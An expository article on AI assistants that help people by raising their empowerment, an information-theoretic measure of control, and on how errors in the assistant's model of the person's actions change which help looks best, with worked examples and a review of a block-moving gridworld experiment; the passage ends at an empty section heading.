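# Helping others by increasing their empowerment when the model of what their actions do is wrong

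## Helping without knowing the goal, and the model this requires

Assistance via empowerment is an approach to building artificial agents, here called assistants, that help a person whose goal they do not know. The person may be a human being or a simulated stand-in. The assistant helps by expanding the range of outcomes the person's own actions can bring about, rather than by guessing the goal. Researchers measure this range with quantities from information theory, chiefly one called empowerment. To compute empowerment, the assistant needs an estimate of what the person's actions cause. When that estimate is wrong, the assistant can give the person options they cannot use.

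*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces the idea with a drawing of a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. One version of the robot uses goal inference, which means guessing the person's goal from their behaviour and helping them reach it. It guesses B, so it helps with the wrong door. The other version works out that opening both B and C would increase the person's control over where they end up. Opening A and D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

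Du and colleagues want to avoid guessing a person's goal for two reasons. The first is that goal inference fails when people do not act in the roughly rational way it assumes, or when the true goal is missing from the list of candidates. The second is that they care about who does the work. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could clear a path or carry the person through, but only clearing a path leaves the person as the main actor.

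But the second robot in the drawing still uses the width of door A relative to the person's body and the floor plan behind doors C and D. Neither is a fact about the person's goals, and a mistake about either one changes which doors seem worth opening.

### Empowerment as a quantity

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, with details such as where the person stands and which doors are open. An action is something an agent can do in one step, and a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics model is the assistant's estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and everyone's actions.

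Two notions from information theory do the rest. Entropy, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), measures uncertainty about an outcome in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For an action A and a later state S it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known.

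In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel. The agent puts in a sequence of n actions and gets out whatever its own sensor reads n steps later. They defined empowerment as the capacity of that channel, the largest mutual information over all possible ways of choosing the sequence:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

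The agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and does not react to anything along the way. Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions do not affect what it senses.

Mutual information depends both on how an agent picks its actions and on what those actions cause. Capacity is the maximum over all ways of picking them, so, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, it depends only on what the actions cause. Once someone has fixed the list of actions, the sensor and the number of steps, a person's empowerment depends only on the dynamics, not on the person's wants or habits. This makes empowerment attractive for an assistant that doesn't know the goal, but it also means that errors in the dynamics model directly affect the calculated empowerment.

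When every action sequence has exactly one outcome, the formula reduces to log₂ N, where N is the number of states the agent can reach. Knowing the sequence leaves no uncertainty about the state, so H(S | A) is 0 and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is largest when all N states are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one sequence for each state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

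The drawing of the doors has no numbers, but we can calculate empowerment by assuming the person can either stay put or walk through an open door. With every door shut, the person can be in only one place, so empowerment is 0 bits. Opening B allows two places, which gives 1 bit. Opening B and C allows three places, which gives about 1.58 bits. Opening all four doors still allows only three places, so empowerment stays at about 1.58 bits.

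*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a review, reproduces a larger case, a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can step in four directions or wait. The agent has 3,125 possible five-step sequences, but most end in the same few cells. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cells, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, where it can reach 46.

When outcomes are uncertain, counting them is not enough, and empowerment is usually computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with equal weight on every action sequence and repeatedly shifts weight towards the sequences whose outcomes differ most from the average. Someone has to supply its input, a table giving the probability of each outcome for each sequence.

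### Two relatives: effective empowerment and choice

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) drops the maximization and defines *effective* empowerment through the mutual information between the person's current single action and a future state, under the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. The future state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, and the full objective sums these terms over time, discounting later ones. The practical reason for dropping the maximization is that an assistant only has data from how people currently behave, not from the policy that would reach the maximum. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses the same kind of quantity, which it calls action empowerment, for its baseline methods.

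In the door example, suppose B and C are both open, and the person goes through B nine times in ten and otherwise stays put. Empowerment is still 1.58 bits, but effective empowerment for that step is about 0.47 bits. Closing C would not change the effective empowerment, because this person never uses C. Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants from the assistant. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents it as a merit, because the assistant then directs its help towards the states the person heads for instead of towards all states.

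Choice is a count, or the entropy, of the states another agent may end up in. It leaves out the agent's actions, so an assistant can estimate it from a record of states without identifying any action. When outcomes are certain, a count of reachable states ranks situations exactly as empowerment does. When outcomes depend on chance, the two measures can differ. For example, if a moving walkway drops the person behind B or behind C with equal probability, whatever the person does, the entropy of the end state, and therefore choice, is 1 bit. Empowerment is 0 because the person's action gives no information about where the person lands.

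The three quantities require different information. Estimating choice requires a forecast of where the person may go, but choice does not distinguish control from luck. Estimating effective empowerment requires examples of the person's actions and what followed. Estimating full empowerment requires the consequences of every action open to the person, including actions nobody has seen them take.

### From an agent's own motive to a motive for helping

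Empowerment was first studied as something an agent raises for itself, and the work described here all takes that approach rather than offering a theory of help. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single measure that could stand in for several things organisms seem to pursue, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. One of their precedents was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, quote the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster on the same idea: "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices."

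About a decade later, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton applied the idea to somebody else's empowerment. For their 2016 paper, *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, they built a computer-controlled companion, or non-player character (NPC), for a simple dungeon game. The companion picks the action with the highest weighted sum of three expected quantities: the player's empowerment (weighted 0.5), its own empowerment (0.2), and its influence on what the player will sense (0.3). In one scene an enemy is about to shoot the player. A dead player has zero empowerment, so the companion kills the enemy, though it has no rule to protect anyone. When the weight on the player's empowerment is zero, the companion no longer protects the player. The evidence is qualitative, because the researchers built the scenes themselves and describe what the companion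 did in them.

Salge and Polani (2017) apply the idea to robots in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* and trace it to a 2014 workshop paper they wrote with Glackin. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks the person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes it would stand there. Du and colleagues then worked with real people, and to their knowledge were the first to use the concept successfully with them in an assistance task.

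### What the assistant still has to estimate

Salge and Polani acknowledge that to compute a person's empowerment, a robot must identify the person in its surroundings and model which actions they can take, how they sense the world and what their body can do. It also needs a forward model of the surroundings to predict what each action causes. Finally, it needs a horizon, the number of steps ahead to look, and a prediction of how everyone else will act over those steps.

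The empowerment calculation ignores any action missing from the list, however useful it is to the person, and counts every action on the list as a real option, even one the person does not have, like squeezing through door A. The person's senses matter too, because empowerment only counts differences the agent can perceive. In a grid world from the 2013 review by Salge and colleagues, an agent that can push a box but cannot sense it has the same empowerment everywhere, just as if there were no box. An assistant that was wrong about what the person can sense would therefore protect the wrong abilities.

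The model's assumptions about other agents are easy to overlook, but changing one of them changed how the dungeon companion behaved. At first its forecast treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Standing in the player's line of fire therefore lowered the companion's expected empowerment, and it could end up fleeing from the player it was there to support. Guckelsberger and colleagues added a "trust" rule, which deletes from the forecast any player action likely to cut the companion's empowerment to zero. After that, staying near the player scored better, although the game's rules had not changed. This is not yet a case of misdirected help, because the companion was estimating its own empowerment and not the player's. But estimating a person's empowerment requires the same kind of assumption whenever a bystander (another agent in the environment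 whom the assistant is not trying to help) can get in the person's way.

Du and colleagues treat the horizon as a free setting, but it can be too short or too long. Salge and colleagues note that an agent looking one step ahead scores the same in a tiny room with walls one step away as in an open field. With a very long horizon, the agent can reach every cell from every other cell, so the score is again the same everywhere. The dungeon companion protected the player only if its lookahead was larger than the player's remaining health points, because otherwise the player's death lay outside the forecast. Adding noise to the transition probabilities, so that a wounded character's actions fail more often, fixed this. Salge and Polani raise a harder version of the problem, in which a short-horizon assistant would count a restriction, such as an environmental law, but miss its much later benefits.

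An assistant that increases empowerment does not need to know the person's goal, but it still needs all of these items. Goal inference needs most of them too, because inferring a goal from what someone did requires some idea of what else they could have done and where it would have led. The maximization also makes the score for a given state independent of the person's habits, but habits can still matter because the assistant has to forecast which state the person will be in when the score applies.

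The main question is whether it is easier to get right what a person's actions cause than what the person wants. It plainly is for doors, but that is much less obvious for a novice handling a spacecraft's thrusters or a programmer writing the next line of code.

### Where the model comes from, and what a poor one does

In the 2013 review, Salge and colleagues treat getting the model as a problem outside the theory. Either somebody supplies the model or a separate learning method produces it, and much of the early work assumed the agent had a sufficiently accurate one. An early exception used AIBO, a robot dog, which moved its head in a regular pattern while its camera recorded what changed. The researchers used those records to build tables of probabilities and sort situations into groups. If a group mixed situations in which the same action had different effects, the outcomes looked less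 certain and the computed empowerment was lower.

They expect that, in general, a state will be valued less when the model is very uncertain about what actions do there. They leave open how an agent could distinguish a state that really is random from one it has not yet learned about. Salge and Polani later state outright that the two are equivalent for empowerment, and that an agent still in training will undervalue places with rich possibilities that its model cannot yet resolve. Both texts argue this from the definition, and both concern an agent's model of its *own* actions. Applied to assistance, the argument implies that an assistant with a vague model of what the person can do with a tool will see little value in handing it over.

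The 2013 review also warns that a bad model can make the empowerment estimate too high. If an agent has very few observations and sorts them into many fine categories, each action can seem to have its own distinct outcome, and the estimate reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, in every state. The estimate can also be too high when the model is wrong but certain. If the model wrongly represents door A as wide enough, no uncertainty lowers the estimate, which then includes an option that doesn't exist.

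Salge and colleagues stress that the probabilities in the table have to be causal. They must describe what happens when something sets the action from outside, not merely what tends to follow the action. A lone agent can learn this by trying things, but an assistant usually cannot make the person act, so it has to learn by watching. This can mislead it, because people choose their actions for reasons. If someone calls the lift only when a guard is there to unlock it, every recorded call will have worked. An assistant that learned from that record would count the lift as an option at midnight, after the guard has gone home.

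## How a wrong model changes which help looks best: a worked example

Many errors in a dynamics model do not harm the person being helped. If an assistant scores its possible acts by the person's estimated empowerment, an error does harm only when it causes a worse act to score higher than a better one. The following example, set in a small building, shows when that happens.

The person uses a wheelchair and can reach two rooms on the ground floor. Six more rooms are upstairs, and the lift is out of order. The assistant only has time either to clear the boxes off the stairs or to open a side door to two more ground-floor rooms. Every journey the person can make succeeds, so their empowerment is log₂ of the number of rooms they can reach.

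In the assistant's model, however, the person can walk. Clearing the stairs would then put eight rooms within reach (3 bits) and opening the side door only four (2 bits), so the assistant clears the stairs. The person can still reach only two rooms (1 bit), which is 1 bit less than if the assistant had opened the side door.

The estimate for the stairs was 2 bits too high, but the person lost only 1 bit. If the model had wrongly included only one upstairs room, the stairs would have scored log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and the assistant would have opened the door, so the person would have lost nothing.

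An assistant can also miss something the person can do. Suppose somebody corrects the entry for the stairs and a mechanic repairs the lift. The person can use the lift, so they can now reach eight rooms, but the assistant's list of their actions doesn't include using it. Crates stand in front of the side door. The assistant can drag them down the corridor or leave them in front of the lift, which is closer. Both acts score 2 bits in the model, so even the slightest preference for less work leads the assistant to leave the crates in front of the lift. The person goes from eight rooms to four, while the assistant's estimate of their empowerment rises from 1 bit to 2.

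| Act | In the model | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the stairs (lift broken) | 8 rooms, 3 bits | 2 rooms, 1 bit |
| Open the side door (lift broken) | 4 rooms, 2 bits | 4 rooms, 2 bits |
| Move the crates in front of the lift | 4 rooms, 2 bits | 4 rooms, 2 bits |
| Move the crates down the corridor | 4 rooms, 2 bits | 10 rooms, 3.32 bits |

Missing an option is probably the harder mistake to discover. Once the stairs are clear, the assistant can notice that the person never goes up, although it might attribute this to lack of interest. But the person cannot show that they know how to use the lift while the crates block it.

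### Unreliable buttons and swapped buttons

So far each action has had only one possible outcome. Now suppose a panel with two buttons controls two doors, and each press opens the matching door with probability 0.9 and the other door otherwise. The person's empowerment over the doors is 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If each press opened the matching door with probability 0.5, the buttons would have no influence on which door opens, and empowerment would be 0.

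As with the moving walkway, entropy does not distinguish the good panel from the useless one. If the person presses both buttons equally often, entropy is 1 bit for either panel, so an assistant that measures choice by entropy has no reason to repair the useless panel or to avoid breaking the good one.

An assistant that uses empowerment can distinguish the panels if its model has roughly the right amount of noise. If the model assumes a button works with probability 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9, it calculates 0.92 bits instead of 0.53. The score is most sensitive near certainty. Reducing the probability from 1 to 0.99 lowers the score by 0.08 bits, while reducing it from 0.51 to 0.50 lowers the score by about 0.0003 bits.

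In continuous systems, the assumed noise can determine the result almost entirely. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, computed empowerment for simulated pendulums and a bicycle. They point out that with too little noise, every sequence of actions has a distinct outcome, so every state scores close to the maximum, while with too much noise, the outcomes overlap and the score no longer separates one action from another. They had no systematic way to set the noise level, so they used trial and error.

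The agent's assumed strength also matters. In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues describe how giving a pendulum's motor more power in the calculation can reverse the ranking of two positions. With enough power, the pendulum stays hanging at the bottom instead of swinging upright. An assistant that misjudged a person's strength could similarly reverse the ranking of two options, even if the rest of its model were correct.

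Some errors leave the score unchanged. Suppose the assistant's model swaps the two buttons. Empowerment is still 0.53 bits, because it depends on how reliably the person can choose between outcomes, not on which button goes with which door. The same is true if the model has the side door leading to a library and an office when it leads to a kitchen and a workshop. Such errors affect goal inference much more. If an assistant with the swapped buttons saw the person press "left", it would conclude that they wanted the right-hand door. Even for empowerment, the error is harmless only while the assistant is valuing the panel, and it matters if the assistant also has to predict where the person will be next.

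### How much an error can cost

There is a simple limit on the damage from one choice. Let C(x) be the person's true empowerment after act x, let Ĉ(x) be the assistant's estimate, and suppose no estimate is off by more than ε bits. Let a be the act with the highest estimate and b the act that is really best. Then

C(a) ≥ Ĉ(a) − ε ≥ Ĉ(b) − ε ≥ C(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because the assistant preferred a. So the person loses at most 2ε. The exact loss is the overestimate of a plus the underestimate of b, minus a's estimated lead over b. For the stairs and the side door, this is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 bit, well below the maximum of 4 bits.

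*Maximal-Capacity Discrete Memoryless Channel Identification* (Egger, Bitar and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a problem in communications, in which an engineer can send test signals over several noisy channels and has to find the one with the highest capacity. Empowerment is a channel capacity, and each of the assistant's acts leaves the person with a different channel, so the assistant's problem is nearly the same. The number of test signals the method needs grows at least with the inverse square of the gap in capacity between the best channel and the others, so halving the gap takes at least four times as many signals. In their simulations, narrowing the smallest gap from about 0.13 to 0.08 required more additional signals than doubling the number of channels from 10 to 20. The method also sends every input equally often, which an assistant can't ask of a person going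 about their day.

The 2ε limit applies to errors in the scores, but the assistant's errors are in the table of probabilities used to compute them. *Continuity of Channel Parameters and Operations under Various DMC Topologies* (2017) proves that capacity is continuous in that table. A small enough change in the table changes the mutual information by less than any chosen amount, simultaneously for every way of picking actions, so the maximum can't change by more than that amount. The proof doesn't give a rate at which capacity changes with the table.

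A rate follows from a theorem of Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*. They bound how far a conditional entropy can move when a given share of the probability sits on the wrong outcomes. To apply it, write the mutual information as H(A) − H(A | S), the uncertainty about the action minus what remains once the later state is known. For any fixed way of picking actions, H(A) is the same in the model and in reality, so only the second term can be wrong. If the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability for each of the N action sequences, then

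|Ĉ − C| ≤ ε log₂(N − 1) + h(ε), for ε up to 1 − 1/N.

The two-button example shows that this bound can't be improved in general. If the model treats the buttons as perfect but they really work nine times in ten, ε is 0.1 and the bound is h(0.1), or 0.47 bits. The model puts empowerment at 1 bit when it is really 0.53 bits, so the actual error is also 0.47 bits.

The bound loosens as the horizon grows, because N, the number of action sequences, grows quickly. The 10-by-10 maze from the 2013 review has 3,125 five-step sequences. If the model misplaces 5% of the probability for each sequence, a score could shift by up to 0.87 bits, and the resulting choice could lose up to 1.73 bits. The best and worst cells in that maze differ by only 2.06 bits. These are worst-case figures, and ordinary errors would presumably have smaller effects.

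The bound gives no protection in the wheelchair case. In the model, the action "go up to room 5" always ends in room 5, but in fact it never does, so the model has misplaced all of the probability. Continuity helps when the probabilities are slightly off, but not when the model assumes the wrong body for the person or leaves out the person's action, as with the lift.

### The act with the highest estimate

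Now suppose the errors are random and each estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate will still be too high on average, because the act it belongs to is more likely than the others to have an upward error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Take ten acts that are all equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 bits. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest estimate is too high by 0.46 bits on average. With a hundred acts, it is too high by 0.75 bits on average.

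If the ten acts really are equal, the person loses nothing when the assistant picks the one that looks best. The person can lose when the assistant compares that act with an option whose value it estimates accurately, such as doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing is worth exactly 2 bits and each of the ten acts is really worth 1.7. The best-looking act will have an estimated value of about 2.16 bits on average, so the assistant will usually choose it and leave the person 0.3 bits worse off. An assistant that considers more acts is more likely to make this mistake.

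Unequal errors make the problem worse. If ten acts are equally good, but five have errors of 0.1 bits and the other five have errors of 0.5 bits, the act that looks best will usually come from the second group, which the assistant knows less about.

### What a handful of observations looks like

Small samples also tend to make empowerment look higher than it is. Suppose the building gets a new panel with four buttons and eight doors, but the panel is faulty and every press opens one of the eight doors at random. The person's true empowerment over the doors is 0. The assistant has seen each button pressed once and uses the observed frequencies as its probabilities, so it treats each button as always opening the door it opened that time. If the four presses opened four different doors, which happens 41% of the time, the panel appears to offer log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control, as much as the side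 door. The assistant gets the correct answer, 0, only if all four presses opened the same door, which has a 1 in 512 chance of happening.

Neuroscientists know this problem well because they use a limited number of trials to estimate how much nerve responses reveal about a stimulus. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015) explains that chance variation makes the responses to different stimuli look more different than they are, so estimated mutual information is usually too high. In one of the paper's simulations, this bias became negligible only when the number of trials per stimulus was at least 32 times the number of possible responses. At that ratio, the assistant would have to see each of the four buttons pressed 256 times.

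*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the bias when data are plentiful as (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) for r actions, s outcomes and n observations. Dividing by ln 2 converts this from nats to bits. For the faulty panel, the bias is 0.04 bits after 400 presses and 0.38 bits after 40. The bias is larger for empowerment, because the maximization favours whichever buttons happened to look most distinct.

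Subtracting the bias fails when data are sparse, which is when the correction matters most. After four presses, the formula puts the bias at 3.8 bits, so the panel's corrected score would be −1.8 bits, which is impossible. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports the same failure in measurements on neural networks, where sparse data drove the corrected value as low as −3.17 bits. With the sparsest data, three other standard corrections gave values within 0.07 bits of the ceiling, so they left nearly all of the error in place without producing a negative score that would reveal it.

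The bias goes the other way for entropy. The function −p log p curves downwards, so its average over fluctuating frequencies is lower than its value at the true probability. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves from this that the simple estimate is too low on average. If a person visits eight rooms equally often, the true entropy is 3 bits, but an estimate from four visits can't exceed 2 bits. So when records are equally short, an assistant that estimates choice from past visits would tend to undervalue unfamiliar places, while one that estimates empowerment from raw frequencies would tend to overvalue them.

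A very uncertain model can also give a *low* empowerment score, as Salge and colleagues expect, because the result depends on how the model fills in what it hasn't observed. If we keep the same four presses and four different doors, but start every button with one imaginary observation of each door, every button's outcomes are spread over all eight doors and the estimate drops from 2 bits to 0.04. That is nearly right for the faulty panel, but far too low for a new panel that worked perfectly, where the true figure is 2 bits.

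### Raising the score where the model is uncertain

Jung and his co-authors had to deal with undervaluation of this kind, since their agent begins with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. It learns by Gaussian process regression, a method that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. Before each step the agent predicts where every available action would take it and computes its empowerment c there. It then adjusts the score:

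adjusted score = c + (u − u_min)/(u_max − u_min) × (log N − c).

Here u is the variance of the prediction, u_min and u_max are its smallest and largest possible values, and N is the number of action sequences the agent could carry out within its horizon. The score stays at c when the variance is smallest and rises to log N, the maximum possible empowerment, when the variance is largest. This approach is usually called "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

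They tested it on a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one swing. With five motor settings and three-step sequences, there are 125 possible sequences (N), so the ceiling is 6.97 bits. The agent brought the pendulum upright after about 250 steps, within its first episode, and its behaviour had settled by the third. RMAX, a standard exploration algorithm, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the space. The two agents differ in both learning method and objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the adjustment.

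The rule is reasonable for that agent because it corrects itself. When an inflated score leads the agent to try the uncertain action, the same agent takes the risk and learns from the result. Its model improves, the variance falls and the bonus disappears.

Neither of these holds automatically when the options belong to someone else. The formula also can't be copied literally, because u is uncertainty about the agent's own next step. An assistant may be quite sure what happens when it moves some boxes and have no idea whether the person can climb stairs. For the rule to transfer, u has to stand for uncertainty about what the *person's* actions would do.

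Suppose it does, and return to the day when the lift was broken. The assistant's best estimate for clearing the stairs is now the correct 1 bit, but it is unsure, with u at 60% of its range. If log N is 3 bits, the adjusted score is 1 + 0.6 × (3 − 1) = 2.2, which beats the side door's score of 2. The assistant clears the stairs but learns almost nothing, because only the person can test them and they have no reason to try. The assistant stays uncertain, so the bonus remains and it clears the stairs again the next day. If the person does try the stairs, they risk a fall and the assistant does not.

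So the original justification, that exploring now benefits the explorer later, doesn't apply here. A designer who wanted the rule in an assistant would need a different justification, perhaps that the act takes little effort and is easy to undo, or that the person has agreed to be part of the experiment. Often the assistant could ask whether the person can use the stairs.

The opposite rule, marking down every uncertain option, isn't safe either. An assistant that doubted whether the person could work the lift would treat the lift as nearly worthless and put the crates in front of it. The better policy in the building is to assume that the person can use any option an act might remove, but to require some evidence first when an act would only add an option. This policy favours leaving things as they are, and a person with very few options may need an assistant that takes more chances.

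### Experiments that change the model

The results in this example follow from definitions and arithmetic. There seems to be no published experiment that corrupts an assistant's model of what a person's actions do and then measures how much empowerment the person loses. In their 2014 work on agents that rebuild their surroundings, Salge and colleagues assume an exact model to study empowerment separately from learning.

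*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) turns the earlier dungeon companion into an adversary that tries to lower the player's empowerment. It keeps the companion's altered model, in which a wounded character's actions become more likely to fail in proportion to the health it has lost, although the game's original rules contain no such effect. For a character that can stay put or step in four directions, losing half its health cuts one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 1 bit under this model. As with the companion, the alteration makes up for a short horizon, here three steps. A deliberately wrong model can therefore improve behaviour, but the study is qualitative and doesn't measure the altered model's drawbacks.

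The closest thing to a systematic study of mismatched models comes from research on goal inference. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants to help build structures out of blocks without being told the design. Each assistant trained with one of eight simulated humans and was then tested with all eight. Assistants did best when they had trained with simulated humans that combined imitation of real players with planning. They did worst after training with ones that had learned to play by reinforcement learning, which the paper takes as a warning against modelling people as rational. This is good evidence that the choice of human model affects how well an assistant helps. But the eight models differ in how the human acts, not in what those actions cause, and the score measures progress on a goal, not empowerment.

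A direct test would be easy to run. A simulated assistant could choose its actions using a table with one wrong entry, and the experimenter could then compute the simulated person's empowerment from the correct table. Computing it from the assistant's own table would miss the harm, because by that measure the crates in front of the lift count as help.

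## The block-moving assistant: assuming the person can move anywhere

The block-moving experiment of Du and colleagues is nearly the reverse of that test. They gave some assistants a wrong list of goals but a correct assumption about how the person moves. The setting is a gridworld, a simulated floor of square cells, in which a person always takes the step that brings them closest to a goal cell. The person starts out surrounded by blocks that are too heavy for them to move. The assistant can move a block to any adjacent open cell. It sees the person and the blocks, but not the goal.

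The assistant assumes that the person can move into any adjacent free cell. It samples 1,000 trajectories and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. An end state includes the positions of the person and the blocks. The paper doesn't state the size of the grid, the horizon, or whether blocks move during the sampled trajectories. If the blocks don't move, including their positions doesn't change the count. If the assistant keeps moving them, the count includes outcomes the person did not cause, and is closer to choice than to empowerment.

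Sampling also biases the count towards nearby cells. If the person has the same five moves as the agent in the 10-by-10 maze, only one of the 3,125 five-step sequences ends five cells due north. A sample of 1,000 random sequences would miss that cell 73% of the time.

Du and colleagues ran 100 trials from each of two kinds of start, with random goals. In the corner start, two blocks trap the person in a corner of the grid. In the centre start, the person has a block on each of their four sides. A trial fails if the person hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The goal-inference assistants keep a probability for each candidate goal and update it after each of the person's actions. Some consider two candidates, and others consider every cell on the grid.

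| Assistant | Corner: success, mean steps | Centre: success, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |

The step counts leave out failed trials, so the 2.27 in the fourth row covers only the half of the trials that succeeded. Empowerment succeeded in every trial, but from the centre it took nearly twice as long as goal inference with a short, correct list. A variance-based substitute for empowerment, which needs less computation, succeeded in 99% of corner trials and all centre trials but was even slower.

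### How a block ends up on the goal

The failures happen when the assistant is mistaken or unsure about the goal and moves a block onto it. The person walks up to the block and waits. Du and colleagues say the person can then do nothing more to inform the assistant, so the two stay stuck until time runs out.

On their project page, Du and colleagues explain that empowerment avoids this because blocking the person would reduce their empowerment. Every block has to stand somewhere, and the assistant doesn't know which cell is the goal. But the person walks towards the goal, so a block on it ends up right beside them. On an open floor with a horizon of two steps, the person can reach 13 cells when no block is nearby. A block beside them removes its own cell and the one behind it, leaving 11. Wherever the assistant moves that block, the count rises to 12, so it moves the block and the person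 steps onto the goal. On this basis, Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would infer goals but switch to empowerment when the person gets stuck.

When every cell is a candidate, the true goal is always on the list, so a wrong list of goals can't explain the 50% figure. The assistant fails because it acts on a guess while it is still uncertain. An assistant that understood why the person was waiting could work out that the goal was under the block, because someone heading for another cell would have kept walking. Whether the assistant in the experiment could have done so depends on how it turned actions into probabilities, and a reviewer for NeurIPS, where Du and colleagues published the work, asked exactly how the method did this. The result shows that one version of goal inference fails here, and a better one might fail less often.

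### If the person moves differently

The empowerment assistant was never tested with a wrong assumption about movement. Another reviewer noted that in both of the paper's test environments, having more reachable states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal. To see what a wrong assumption would do, we can keep the open floor and the two-step horizon, and have the assistant always make the move that gives the highest count of reachable states.

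Suppose a raised edge stops the person from stepping west out of the central starting cell. The four blocks look equally worth moving to the assistant, so it starts with the west block one time in four. It then counts four reachable cells (2 bits), although the person still can't leave the starting cell. Its next move opens the east side, because that raises the count most, and the person walks out. The error adds one move in a quarter of the trials, but the success rate stays at 100% because the assistant can keep moving blocks until the person gets out. If it could move only one block, it would leave the person trapped in a quarter of the trials.

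Pushing makes a much larger difference. Suppose the person can push a block ahead of them if the cell beyond it is free. The count includes the blocks' positions, so each push can create a new end state.

| Situation | If the person cannot push | If the person can push |
|---|---|---|
| No block nearby | 13 states, 3.70 bits | 13 states, 3.70 bits |
| One block beside the person | 11 states, 3.46 bits | 16 states, 4 bits |
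| Blocks on all four sides | 1 state, 0 bits | 21 states, 4.39 bits |

The assistant in the experiment assumes that the person cannot push blocks. If the person can, the assistant treats a useful block as an obstacle and moves it out of reach. Its estimate of the person's empowerment rises from 3.46 bits to 3.70, while the true value falls from 4 bits to 3.70. The success rate would not show this loss, because the person can still walk to any goal cell. The loss would matter to someone who wanted the block itself, perhaps to prop a door open.

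The opposite mistake is far worse. An assistant that wrongly believed the person could push blocks would value the four-block trap at 4.39 bits, more than an open floor. Moving any block would lower the assistant's count from 21 to 20, so it would leave them all in place. The person would never get out, so the success rate would be close to zero, below every figure for goal inference in the experiment.

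But goal inference would probably fail here too. An assistant that also falsely believed the person could move anywhere would see them standing still and conclude that they were already where they wanted to be.

### The case for leaving goals out

Even so, dropping goals arguably removes a source of error, because goal inference needs a list of candidate goals and a rule for how goals lead to behaviour, as well as a dynamics model. The dynamics are also easier to check. Anyone can see whether the person is able to step into a free cell, and this doesn't depend on what the person wants.

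Watching the person for longer doesn't necessarily reveal their goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer a reward function, a numerical score for what someone wants, from behaviour. Behaviour alone doesn't determine both the rewards and the person's beliefs about what their actions do. By the paper's count, a grid of 25 cells with five possible moves has 3,226 unknowns, while a perfect record of behaviour supplies only 100 independent numbers. Researchers usually supply the missing information by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, or that the rewards have a simple form. Rewards that fit the observed behaviour equally well can also predict different behaviour once the effects of the person's actions change, and the assistant constantly changes those effects by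 moving blocks.

The behaviour model, the rule linking a person's goals to their behaviour, is no easier to learn. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer a person's rewards and their behaviour model at the same time. The paper proposes learning the behaviour model from other data instead. Simply assuming a behaviour model is risky. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly treating people as noisily rational (more likely to choose better actions) harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

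Goal inference also needs to know what the person *thinks* an action will do, while empowerment depends only on what the action really does. This advantage of empowerment is smaller than it looks, because an option is not much use to someone who doesn't know about it. In the LessWrong forum discussion *AvE Assistance via Empowerment*, one commenter argued that human power is best measured by the plans people can discover, and that accurate models of humans seem hard to get.

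*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives a recent version of the argument for leaving out people's actual goals, which is that goals change and can't be identified from behaviour. Its method still assumes a model of how people would behave given each possible goal, and a structural understanding of the transition probabilities.

### The same error in both methods

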